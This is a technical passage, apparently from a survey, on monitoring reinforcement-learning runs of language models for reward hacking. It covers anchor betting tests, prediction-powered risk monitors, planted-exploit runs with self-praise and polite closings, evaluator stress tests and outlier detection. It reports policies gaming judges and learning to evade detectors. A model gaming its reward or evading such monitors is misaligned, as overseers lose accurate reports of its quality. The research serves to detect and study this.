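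The test runs two series of bets on each scoring criterion. One multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda_i(u_i - u_0)$ at each step and gains if the judge becomes more lenient. The other uses $1 - \lambda_i(u_i - u_0)$ and gains if the judge becomes stricter. The stake $\lambda_i$ in each series depends only on earlier gaps. While the judge stays the same, a randomly drawn anchor has an expected gap of $u_0$, so both bets are fair.

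With $R$ criteria there are $2R$ bettors, and the test raises an alarm when any of them reaches a wealth of $2R/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, this limits the probability of any false alarm to $\alpha$. For five criteria and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 100.

A guard window of $W$ responses combines the two monitors into a verdict. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or no more than $W$ responses after it, Li's rule blames the judge. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor test stays silent for the next $W$ responses, the rule blames the product. When the judge changes, the two monitors are in a race, and the rule gives the wrong verdict with probability

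$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_{\text{main}} + W < \tau_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $\tau$ is the time of each alarm. A wider window makes this error rarer, but an engineer must then wait longer before blaming the product. It doesn't raise the anchor test's false-alarm rate, because that limit holds however long the test runs.

### Results on recorded scores

Li used 1,498 assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset, scored on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, scored on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and each condition had 60 random seeds. The judge changed at item 300 in one of three ways: a switch to a more lenient Gemini version, a stricter scoring prompt, or an artificial drop of 0.25 in all scores.

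Li also ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5 percent level after every new score, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. The other was Page-Hinkley, with a threshold calibrated on 60 separate streams to produce false alarms in 10 percent of them. The table gives the share of streams with an alarm, with HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second.

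| Detector | No change | Lenient version | Stricter prompt | Artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The repeated z-test has the same detection rate for all three changes because it raised an alarm in every stream. In 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 10 of the 60 TL;DR streams, that alarm came before the judge had changed. Li's table appears to exclude these early alarms from the detection rate. That would also explain why it gives the betting test 97 percent for the lenient version on HelpSteer2, while another of Li's tables reports detection in all 60 streams.

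The result for Page-Hinkley is less conclusive, because its usual running average moves partway with a small shift, while the betting test starts with the exact baseline. A CUSUM with the same baseline would be a closer competitor, but Li did not include one. The betting test does have the practical advantage of needing no calibration streams.

Detecting small changes depends heavily on the number of anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one anchor scoring every 20 items, the betting test detected the lenient version in only 7 percent of streams on either dataset. With 150 anchors and one anchor scoring every eight items, it detected the lenient version in 62 percent of streams on HelpSteer2 and 38 percent on TL;DR.

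To see roughly why, suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across anchors and the judge's scores rise by 0.07. Even well-chosen bets then gain only about $0.07^2/(2 \times 0.25^2) \approx 0.039$ in log wealth per scoring, so reaching a wealth of 100 takes about 117 scorings. Scoring an anchor once every 20 items gives only 45 scorings after the change, while once every five items gives 180. At the higher rate, Li's median delay of 498 items on HelpSteer2 corresponds to about 100 scorings.

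A slow anchor test also produces wrong verdicts. With 50 anchors scored at a rate of one in 20, Li's rule wrongly attributed the artificial drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams. With 200 anchors at one in five, it made this error in no HelpSteer2 streams and 5 TL;DR streams. The stricter prompt was harder to attribute correctly on HelpSteer2, where the rule pointed to the product in 29 of 120 streams with a guard window of 50 items and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, the prompt lowered scores further, so the anchor test detected the change sooner, and the errors fell from 5 with the shorter window to 0 with the longer one.

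The rule never attributed a change to the product when the judge was the lenient version, partly because the main monitor checked only for falling scores, which a lenient judge cannot cause. In training, where rising scores are the concern, a lenient judge would be the more confusing change. Li's rule also attributes the change to the judge when judge and product change together, so an engineer who gets this result during training still has to check for reward hacking.

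All of these experiments replay recorded data, and none of them trains a policy. Li had each judge version score every item once, stored the scores and drew the streams from them. The "worse product" is a selection of stored responses that the strong judge rated low and the cheap judge rated high. The results therefore support using anchors to detect judge changes, but they provide no evidence about reward hacking. The stored scores also make detection a little easier, because an anchor gets the same score every time until the judge changes. A live judge's scores vary between calls, which slows detection and leaves some error in the baseline.

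### Harmful and benign changes in fresh outputs

For fresh outputs, the monitor must ignore changes that come from honest learning. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for a similar problem in deployed classifiers. Most shifts in a classifier's inputs barely affect its accuracy, so they test whether its average loss has risen by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and treat any smaller change as benign. The null hypothesis is

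$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] \le R_0 + \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } t,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on observation $i$ and $R_0$ is the expected loss in the baseline period. The left side is called the running risk.

Baseline labels give an upper confidence bound $U$ on the baseline risk $R_0$. New labels give a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the running risk. This lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the engineer may check it after every label. The test raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$. If the bounds fail with probabilities of at most $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, the probability that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most $\delta_0 + \delta_1$. The loss must be bounded, but its distribution may keep drifting.

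Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred, shifted or drew zigzags over images of handwritten digits, then fed them to a network trained on clean images. Only shifting consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 percentage points, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. When photographs had one of three levels of fog added, only the thickest was consistently harmful. A two-sample test on the images could have raised an alarm for any of these changes.

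An engineer can use Li's gap statistic $u$ as the loss, so that a tolerance of 0.05 in the gap becomes $\varepsilon = 0.025$. With this loss, the test can distinguish runs A and B, which no test on scores alone can do. The gap stays at zero in run A, so the change is benign, but it rises to 0.12 in run B, so the null hypothesis eventually becomes false.

The bounds must account for how much the gap varies. With 200 baseline labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent margin of 0.17 on the gap, larger than the whole effect in run B. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.03. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that bounds using the observed variance were much tighter.

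The running risk reacts slowly because it averages the gap over every step since monitoring began. Suppose the gap jumps by 0.10 at step 200 and the tolerance is 0.05. Even if the gap were known exactly, the running average would not exceed the tolerance until step 400. If the gap climbs steadily to 0.12 over 250 steps, as it might in run B, the average passes 0.05 at about step 209, when the current gap is already 0.10.

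Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point, much as e-detectors start new bettors. This removes most of the dilution, but the guarantee then covers only the average run length. If each test has a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the guaranteed average run length is only 20 steps, so each test needs a much stricter limit.

### Combining a few labels with many scores

People can label only a small part of what a policy writes, but the judge scores all of it. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources to estimate quality. For $N$ unlabelled outputs with scores $S_j$ and $n$ randomly chosen outputs with both scores and labels, the estimate is

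$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - Y_i),$$

the mean judge score minus the mean labelled gap. If 240 unlabelled outputs average 0.70 and 16 labelled ones have an average gap of 0.12, estimated quality is 0.58. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the second term corrects for the judge's average error. For independent outputs its variance is

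$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S-Y)}{n}.$$

The first term is small because there are many scores. The second is small only if the judge makes similar errors on all outputs, so a judge that always scores 0.20 too high is more useful here than one whose errors vary widely but average zero.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this estimate into a monitor. They multiply every judge score in the formula by a weight $w$, which determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. The variance is smallest at

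$$w^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S, Y)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

They estimate this weight from a window of earlier steps. The estimate remains unbiased because the weight doesn't depend on the new data.

The choice of weight matters in training because reward hacking weakens the correlation between scores and quality. The table gives the standard error of estimated quality for 16 labels and 240 unlabelled scores, assuming standard deviations of 0.3 for quality and 0.2 for scores. Using the 16 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.075.

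| Correlation between score and quality | Weight 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.075 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the scores help as much as about 14 extra labels. At 0.1, a fixed weight of 1 makes the estimate worse than it would be without the judge. The best weight avoids this problem, but a weight estimated from earlier steps will be out of date if hacking spreads quickly.

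At each step, Zhang and colleagues calculate a prediction-powered estimate of the loss, average these estimates over time and apply the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the average. The false-alarm guarantee stays the same. With a weight of 1, however, a single step's estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the wider range loosens the confidence bound. The method therefore detects changes sooner only if the judge's scores reduce the variance enough to compensate.

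In their test, a small Qwen model answered questions from several benchmarks, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm near step 500, compared with step 530 using labels alone. Alarms came earlier with better predictors of the correct answer. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest predictor and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The answering model was fixed and could not learn to fool the predictor, so these modest gains may shrink in training.

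glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library that includes this monitor, gives a sense of the delay when drift is slow. It simulates an assistant whose rate of false statements should stay below 30 percent, with 100 judged conversations and 20 human labels a week. On a stable stream at 28 percent, a fresh confidence interval each week produced four false alarms in 50 weeks, and the monitor produced none. In a second stream, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30 percent in week 18. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the rate was about 55 percent. This is one simulated stream, and the confidence level was only 70 percent. A stricter level would have delayed the alarm further.

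Comparing quality with its level at the start of training also misses hacking that undoes only part of an earlier gain, because quality never drops below that baseline. An engineer can take the baseline from a later checkpoint, but should choose the step in advance. If they picked the checkpoint with the highest estimated quality, chance would have inflated that estimate, and later checkpoints would seem worse even if quality had not fallen.

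The gap avoids this problem because it can exceed its starting value while quality is still higher than it was at the start. But unlabelled scores from the same judge add little to an estimate of the gap. With a weight of 1, the mean unlabelled score minus $\hat Q$ equals the mean labelled gap. A second judge that the policy doesn't train against is more useful. Its score can replace the human label on unlabelled outputs, and the labelled outputs can be used to correct its average error. If the exploit also inflates the second judge's scores, the estimate stays unbiased but gains less precision.

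Averages can also hide hacking that affects only one kind of prompt. Li's main monitor uses prediction-powered bets, with the strong judge's scores as the human labels, and runs a separate test for each topic and criterion. In a simulation where only the helpfulness of creative writing declined, and the strong judge scored 30 percent of items, this monitor detected a mild decline in roughly 70 percent of streams. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it. Testing six topics and five criteria separately raises the threshold to 300 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

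### When the policy changes at every step

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a fixed model, but a policy in training changes after every batch. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend their test to classifiers that update themselves on the unlabelled data they encounter. The monitor uses the loss of whichever version was active at each step, and the running risk becomes

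$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p_k)\mid \text{data before step } k\big],$$

where $p_k$ is the model at step $k$. Given the past, $p_k$ is fixed, so its average loss is well defined even though earlier data helped to produce it. With a suitable confidence bound, the false-alarm limit still holds.

The same reasoning should apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, under certain conditions. Each step's labels must come from a random sample of that step's outputs, because labels from step 50 can't be used to detect a trick that the policy learns at step 80. The prediction-powered version needs at least one label per step, but an engineer can group several training steps into one monitoring step. The engineer must set the weight and the sampling rule before seeing the new labels. The labellers must apply the same standard throughout, because the monitor cannot distinguish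 a stricter labeller from a more generous judge.

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive late, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the alarm then applies to an old policy. If labelling takes as long as 20 training steps, even an alarm raised as soon as the labels arrive comes 20 steps after the outputs that caused it.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a monitor that needs no labels after the baseline period. It replaces each unknown loss with a proxy, such as the model's own uncertainty, and counts how often the proxy exceeds a threshold. This gives a valid lower bound on the loss only if missed errors offset any increase in the proxy's false warnings since the baseline period.

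A judge's low scores meet this condition under reward hacking but are useless as a proxy. In the pass/fail example, half of all answers are bad both before and after hacking, but the share that the judge fails drops from 45 to 20 percent. Because the judge never fails a good answer, these shares are lower bounds on the share of bad answers. But the bound falls as hacking spreads, so the monitor raises no alarm. A proxy can reveal hacking only if it responds to bad outputs that the judge rates highly.

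### Correcting for uneven labelling

Hacked outputs tend to score high, so an engineer may want to label more high-scoring outputs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs score high and have an average gap of 0.20, and the other 500 score low and have no gap, so the true average gap is 0.10. If people label 40 high-scoring outputs and 10 low-scoring ones, the plain average of the labelled gaps is 0.16. Switching to this scheme during a run would raise the measured gap by 0.06 even if neither the policy nor the judge had changed.

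Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, correct for this by dividing each labelled error by its chance of selection. If output $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of getting a label, and $\xi_i$ is 1 when it gets one and 0 otherwise, estimated quality is

$$\hat Q_\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i - (S_i - Y_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

where $N$ now counts all outputs, labelled or not. In the example, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02. The corrected gap is $(40 \times 0.20/0.08)/1000 = 0.10$, as it should be. If every output has the same probability, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction-powered estimate. The variance is

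$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q_\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-S)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right),$$

so labels do the most good where the judge makes its largest errors.

The engineer doesn't know in advance where the judge's errors are. Zrnic and Candès label outputs in proportion to the predictor's uncertainty, which is risky when a policy has learned exploits that the judge confidently passes. For a pass/fail judge that reports a probability $p$ of passing, they measure uncertainty as $2\min(p, 1-p)$, so an output at 0.98 is 1/25 as likely to be labelled as one at 0.50. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain an exploit. If each of those 50 has a 1 percent chance of selection, the labelled sample contains none of them 61 percent of the time. If every output instead has a 5 percent chance, this falls to 8 percent.

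The correction keeps the estimate unbiased in both cases, but a single label sampled with probability $\pi = 0.01$ counts as 100 outputs and can dominate the average. Such low probabilities also force a betting test to use very small stakes, so Li limits each stake according to the sampling probability. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adds a safeguard against poor estimates of uncertainty. Choosing half of the labels uniformly at random is a simple precaution that guarantees each output at least half the chance of being labeled that it would have under uniform sampling.

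Varying the labelling rate may not be worth the trouble. In Li's simulations, a rule that sampled more when the cheap judge's scores were close to the alarm level used the strong judge on about three quarters of the items. Another published rule never increased its sampling, because the cheap judge overrated everything. Li also cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that sampling by uncertainty is no better in the long run than sampling at a fixed rate for estimating a mean in this way.

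If the engineer picks outputs to label one at a time and uses earlier labels to guide each choice, the selection probabilities change with every draw. The simple formula then no longer applies if no output can be drawn twice. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) points to unbiased estimators for that case. Under any sampling scheme, the training log must record each output's selection probability at the time of the draw, because it can't be reconstructed from the labels afterwards.

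## How detectors perform on recorded reward hacking

Measuring how well a monitor detects reward hacking requires training runs with a known start to the hacking. Li's comparison of anchor tests had known change points, but these were changes in the judge, not the policy. In an ordinary training run, nobody measures quality at every step, and the policy may exploit several flaws in the judge at once.

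Early work compared finished policies instead of following a training run. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different capability on flawed rewards. In some tasks, at a certain level of capability, behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward fell sharply. Pan et al. therefore proposed anomaly detection, which compares an unknown policy with a trusted one. More recent studies record whole training runs of language models and show that hacking can also spread slowly.

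### Training runs with a planted exploit

Wang and colleagues planted the flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each output against a rubric, and a second judge checks only whether the output has one particular feature. The policy receives the reward

$$S = S_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a fixed output structure, polite closing phrases and self-praise. The log stores both parts of the reward, so the average gap between reward and clean score is known exactly. It is half the share of outputs in which the second judge found the feature.

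Wang and colleagues trained the policy, a small language model called Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, which compares each output's reward with the average for its prompt. They tried each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with checkable requirements) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. Polite closings on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench never became common, perhaps because the policy produced them too rarely there for training to reinforce them much.

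Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the first step at which both the reward gap and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had crossed their thresholds. They tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the gap and 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent for the share, which gave twelve candidate dates for each run. They used the most frequent date as the reference onset and the earliest and latest as its range. The table lists these dates next to those from three detectors that the next subsection describes.

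| Run | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite closings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed | Missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed | Missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed | Missed |
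| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |

All six runs used the same model, algorithm and bonus size, but the latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest. Wang and colleagues relate this to how often the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. They divided the odds of finding the feature in outputs with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in the rest. This ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two self-praise runs and between 0.86 and 1.09 in the other four. A feature that often appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them, even before the policy exploits the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship, but an engineer who suspects a feature can calculate the same ratio from a few hundred labelled outputs.

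A larger bonus also made hacking start earlier. For certain words on HealthBench, the onset moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. Part of this shift may come from how onset is defined, since a larger bonus produces the same gap with fewer hacked outputs. But the share of high-scoring outputs containing the feature also reached 20 percent earlier, at step 80 instead of step 139.

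The definition of onset doesn't require quality to fall, or even to stop rising. On HealthBench's own test, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean score alone reached 47.4. The models that had learned to use certain words or polite closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. Both scored below the model trained on the clean score but above the untrained model, so by these test scores they don't meet the *Correlated Proxies* definition of hacking. The self-praise model does, with a score of 36.1. After training on VerInstruct, all three hacked models did worse than the untrained model on a separate test of instruction following.

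The clean score only approximates quality. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their grades differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. If the policy also learned to exploit the clean judge, the recorded gap would not show it, because that judge's errors appear in both the reward and the clean score. Evaluation with another language model may also fail to detect hacking. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct self-praise model scored 10.5, while the model trained on the clean score scored 8.5.

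### Detectors that read the training log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the onsets without access to the clean score or the bonus. Their detector is a language model agent that can choose which parts of the log to read and run its own analyses. It has access to each step's prompts, outputs, rewards and rubrics. In successful cases, it compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, counted how often the suspected feature occurred at several steps, then searched more closely where the count began to rise.

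The better version of the agent missed the six reference onsets by a total of 120 steps. The fixed-structure run accounts for 82 of these, though the agent's estimate for that run lies within the range of candidate onsets. Measured from the nearest edge of each range, the total error was 11 steps. A detector that gave the same onset step for every run would miss by at least 964 steps in total. A general coding agent that used the same language model without the specialized tools missed by 198.

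The fixed monitors sampled 16 evenly spaced steps, read three outputs from each, and judged every step in isolation. Both versions, with and without scores, missed all three HealthBench runs. On the other three runs, the total error was 217 steps without scores and 300 with them. Answering "301" every time would have given a total error of 362. The steps they named also varied widely across repeated trials, with a standard deviation of about 160 steps without scores and 120 with them, compared with 8 for the agent.

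The small sample explains part of this. If a fifth of outputs contain the feature, a sample of three will contain no examples of it 51 percent of the time. A reader who sees only one step also can't tell that a polite closing has become more common. The monitor didn't catch any more runs when it had access to the scores. This fits the argument that scores can't separate learning from hacking, but it isn't a strong test because the monitor had only a few scores from isolated steps, not the whole stream.

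The agent's results are of little use for estimating detection delay. It worked after training had finished, with the heavily hacked late outputs available for comparison. Those outputs don't exist yet during live training, so dating the onset of hacking to step 86 does not mean the agent would have raised an alarm then. In an exploratory trial, a version of the agent that mainly compared the first and last checkpoints dated the onset in one VerInstruct run to step 631 instead of 116.

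The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because all six test runs contained hacking. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, which would have been a natural control. When repeated trials disagreed about whether to raise an alarm, Wang and colleagues averaged the dates from the trials that raised one and recorded the others separately. An analysis cost about five cents, so an engineer could afford to run the agent every 20 steps, but each analysis would add another chance of a false alarm.

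Someone would also have to check the agent's explanation. In the run with polite closings, both versions of the agent found the onset within 15 steps but attributed the hacking to padding and wordiness. A penalty on long answers based on that diagnosis might leave the closings in place.

### What a CUSUM would face in these runs

This comparison included no CUSUM, ADWIN or two-sample test on the score stream. The reported spread of the features still allows a rough estimate of the rise a CUSUM would have to detect. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the study.

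On HealthBench, the share of high-scoring outputs containing certain words rose from 20 to 60 percent between steps 93 and 111. On VerInstruct, the share of high-scoring outputs with the fixed structure rose from 20 to 30 percent between steps 171 and 311. If the share among all outputs rose equally fast and the clean score stayed flat, a bonus of 0.5 would raise both the mean score and the gap by about 0.011 per step on HealthBench and 0.00036 per step on VerInstruct.

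As in earlier examples, we assume the average score at each step has a standard deviation of 0.02. We also assume that people label 16 outputs per step and that the gap for a single output has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average labelled gap has a standard deviation of 0.0625. The table shows when a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ would raise an alarm if we ignore noise and the stream was flat before the climb.

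| Stream | Quantity | Certain words (fast) | Fixed structure (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Rise per step, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.018 |
| Mean score | Steps to alarm | 5 | 52 |
| Labelled gap | Rise per step, in standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.0057 |
| Labelled gap | Steps to alarm | 10 | 129 |

Hundreds of scores are less noisy than 16 labels, so the score seems to give the faster alarm, but a score stream is rarely flat during training. Runs A and B, the earlier pair with identical score streams, climbed by 0.0004 per step, slightly faster than the slow exploit here. A chart with a fixed baseline would already have raised an alarm because of genuine learning. A chart that compares each step with the previous 20 would still detect the fast exploit after about five steps, but it would never detect the slow one.

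The gap stays level while the policy learns without hacking, provided that judge error doesn't change for other reasons, so its later alarm is better evidence of hacking. With 64 labels per step instead of 16, the alarm for the slow exploit would come after about 73 steps. If quality fell during hacking, the score would rise more slowly than the gap, which would further reduce the score chart's advantage.

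The onset date in the slow run also depends heavily on how onset is defined. The feature had reached 20 percent of high-scoring outputs by step 171, but the reference onset is step 301, probably because the reward gap took longer to reach its threshold. An alarm at step 200 would be 101 steps early measured against the reference onset, but 29 steps late measured against the 20 percent mark.

### Stress tests of the judge

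Another approach is to edit an output and check how its score changes, as in the earlier suggestion to remove self-praise. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) build a detector on this idea in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They extend the earlier work by Shihab and colleagues on games and simulated robots to language models, and report the same precision and recall as before on the original tasks.

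For each output, the stress test creates five versions with a different format, for example with paragraphs turned into bullet points, and five with different wording in the same format. Let $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ the same difference for the reworded ones. The test computes

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

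(with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero) and flags the output if $G$ exceeds 0.6. In one example, a good summary lost 0.08 when its format changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so $G$ is 0.35 and the test doesn't flag it.

The formula can give values of $G$ outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues state. In their example of an exploitative summary, the two differences are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives $G = 1.63$. If the second difference had been −0.40, $G$ would have been negative and the summary would have passed the test. It is also unclear why a good answer should lose points when reworded, since the reworded versions must pass an automatic check that they mean the same as the original.

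The full system combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between judge scores and human labels, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, with two sizes of Llama 3 model, two judges and two training methods. One method, DPO, trains on pairs of outputs that the judge has ranked, not on a stream of rewards. They saved ten checkpoints per run, and three people labelled each of 1,200 pairs of responses.

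The headline figures for language models are 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall. These match the results for summarization scored by GPT-4, which were the best of any task and judge in the same table. Several other tables give 71.7 and 75.2 percent for the full set, which is more plausible as an overall result. Tracking the correlation and checking the reasoning gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.694. Adding the stress test raised it to 0.734.

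These figures come from a set in which about 17 percent of responses were exploitative, a much higher share than early in an episode of hacking. If only 2 percent of outputs were exploitative, a detector with 75.2 percent recall and the reported false-positive rate of 6.2 percent would be correct in only one flag out of five. A monitor therefore needs to track the share of flagged outputs instead of reacting to single flags.

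Akter and colleagues use the detector to intervene in training when it flags more than 10 percent of a batch. In a batch of 50 independent outputs, none of them exploitative, a false-positive rate of 6.2 percent would push the flagged share past that limit in about 9 percent of checks. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60 percent. Basing the limit on the batch size and the number of planned checks would avoid this.

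Akter and colleagues report that, across all conditions, the system's median warning came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline, which they define as a human win rate below 50 percent. With summarization and GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between judge scores and human labels fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the system raised an alarm at the fourth. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it raised an alarm at the third.

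However, the protocol for these warnings is inconsistent. It reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms then, but both of the alarms just mentioned occurred in that period. It also lists human labels at later checkpoints as optional, although the correlation can't be calculated without them. The result therefore supports continued labelling more than it supports a monitor that works without labels. Quality may also have peaked well before the win rate fell below 50 percent, which makes that threshold a late reference point.

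The stress test works well only for the kind of exploit that its edits remove. It caught 76 percent of exploits that depended on format but only 14 percent of confidently stated falsehoods, 12 percent of sycophantic answers and 18 percent of answers with invented citations. Tracking the correlation with human labels caught 67 to 71 percent of each of these last three kinds. Self-praise would need its own edits, so the engineer would again have to suspect it in advance.

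The detectors had trouble with slow changes in games and robot tasks, where two thirds of hacking episodes developed gradually and a quarter began suddenly. Akter and colleagues examined 50 cases the system had missed and attributed 22 percent of them to gradual drift that its windows did not register. A monitor designed only for abrupt transitions, like those Pan and colleagues described, would miss the more common gradual pattern.

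Akter and colleagues report that interventions such as a penalty on exploitative formatting raised the human win rate from 52.1 to 60.4 percent. But using the detector to change the rewards means that the policy is training against it. When the researchers trained models specifically to evade the stress test, its false-positive rate doubled to 12.3 percent and its recall fell by ten percentage points.

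### Outliers in a reward model's representations

A judge score reduces each output to one number, but a learned reward model holds much more information about the output just before it computes the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to detect reward hacking. Its reward model, InfoRM, reduces each output to a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and then calculates the reward from that vector. Training penalizes information in the vector that doesn't help predict human preferences, so the vector should contain little of it.

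The baseline consists of outputs from the model before reinforcement learning. Let $\mu$ be the mean of their vectors and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. For a new output with vector $v$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2 = (v-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the output lies from the baseline, scaled by how much each direction normally varies. If the baseline vectors are jointly normal, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the vector. The monitor counts an output as an outlier when its p-value is below 0.01 and tracks the share of outliers, which should stay near 1 percent if nothing changes.

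With 128 numbers, $d^2$ averages 128 in the baseline and the limit is about 168. About half of the new outputs would exceed that limit if their mean moved by 6.3 standard deviations in one direction, or by 0.56 standard deviations in every direction. A change in only one direction must therefore be large to trigger the test, but a small change in every direction is enough.

Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 label their outputs. The outputs that GPT-4 labeled as hacked had much larger distances than the others. When a standard reward model supplied the rewards, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. On Llama2-7B, the hacked outputs also appeared as outliers on fifteen datasets.

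They also used the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. According to GPT-4's comparisons on two datasets, stopping this way gave a better Llama2-7B model than training to the end or using a KL penalty, the usual method of keeping a policy close to its starting point. This is the most direct evidence here that a drift measure can improve a training decision, but it covers only one language model, and the results appear only in a chart, without numbers for false alarms or delay.

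The labels are another weakness. GPT-4 looked for severe repetition, excessive caution and answers that strayed from the question. These are obvious failures, and the results don't show whether a fluent answer with a sentence of self-praise would also stand out. GPT-4 also judged the quality of the final models, so no human labels support either result.

The method also depends on InfoRM. In a standard reward model's vectors, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs. Commercial APIs don't provide a judge's internal vectors. An engineer could run InfoRM alongside another judge, only as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did when they measured outliers in policies trained on standard reward models.

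The nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent needs checking in each application, because estimating a covariance matrix for 128 numbers takes many outputs. With 500 baseline outputs, the estimated matrix understates the variation in some directions, and more than half of new outputs from the same distribution would exceed the limit. With 5,000, about 2 percent would. Miao and colleagues also remove extreme outputs to bring the baseline closer to a normal distribution, which can shrink the estimated variation further. A simple remedy is to leave some baseline outputs out of the estimate and use the 99th percentile of their distances as the limit.

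Even with a correct limit, the measure detects distance from the starting policy, not judge error. In these experiments, outputs that GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the baseline, but a policy that learned a much better way of answering might move away from it. A new mix of prompt topics could also move the vectors without any change in the policy.

Miao and colleagues also propose using the distance as a penalty, subtracted from the reward during training. The share of outliers then stays low, which they present as further confirmation that the penalty reduces hacking. But a policy that loses reward for large distances will learn to keep them small whether or not it stops exploiting the judge. Their GPT-4 comparisons, which also favour the penalty, are better evidence. An engineer who adopts the penalty needs a different measure to monitor for hacking.

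### Onset dates from earlier runs

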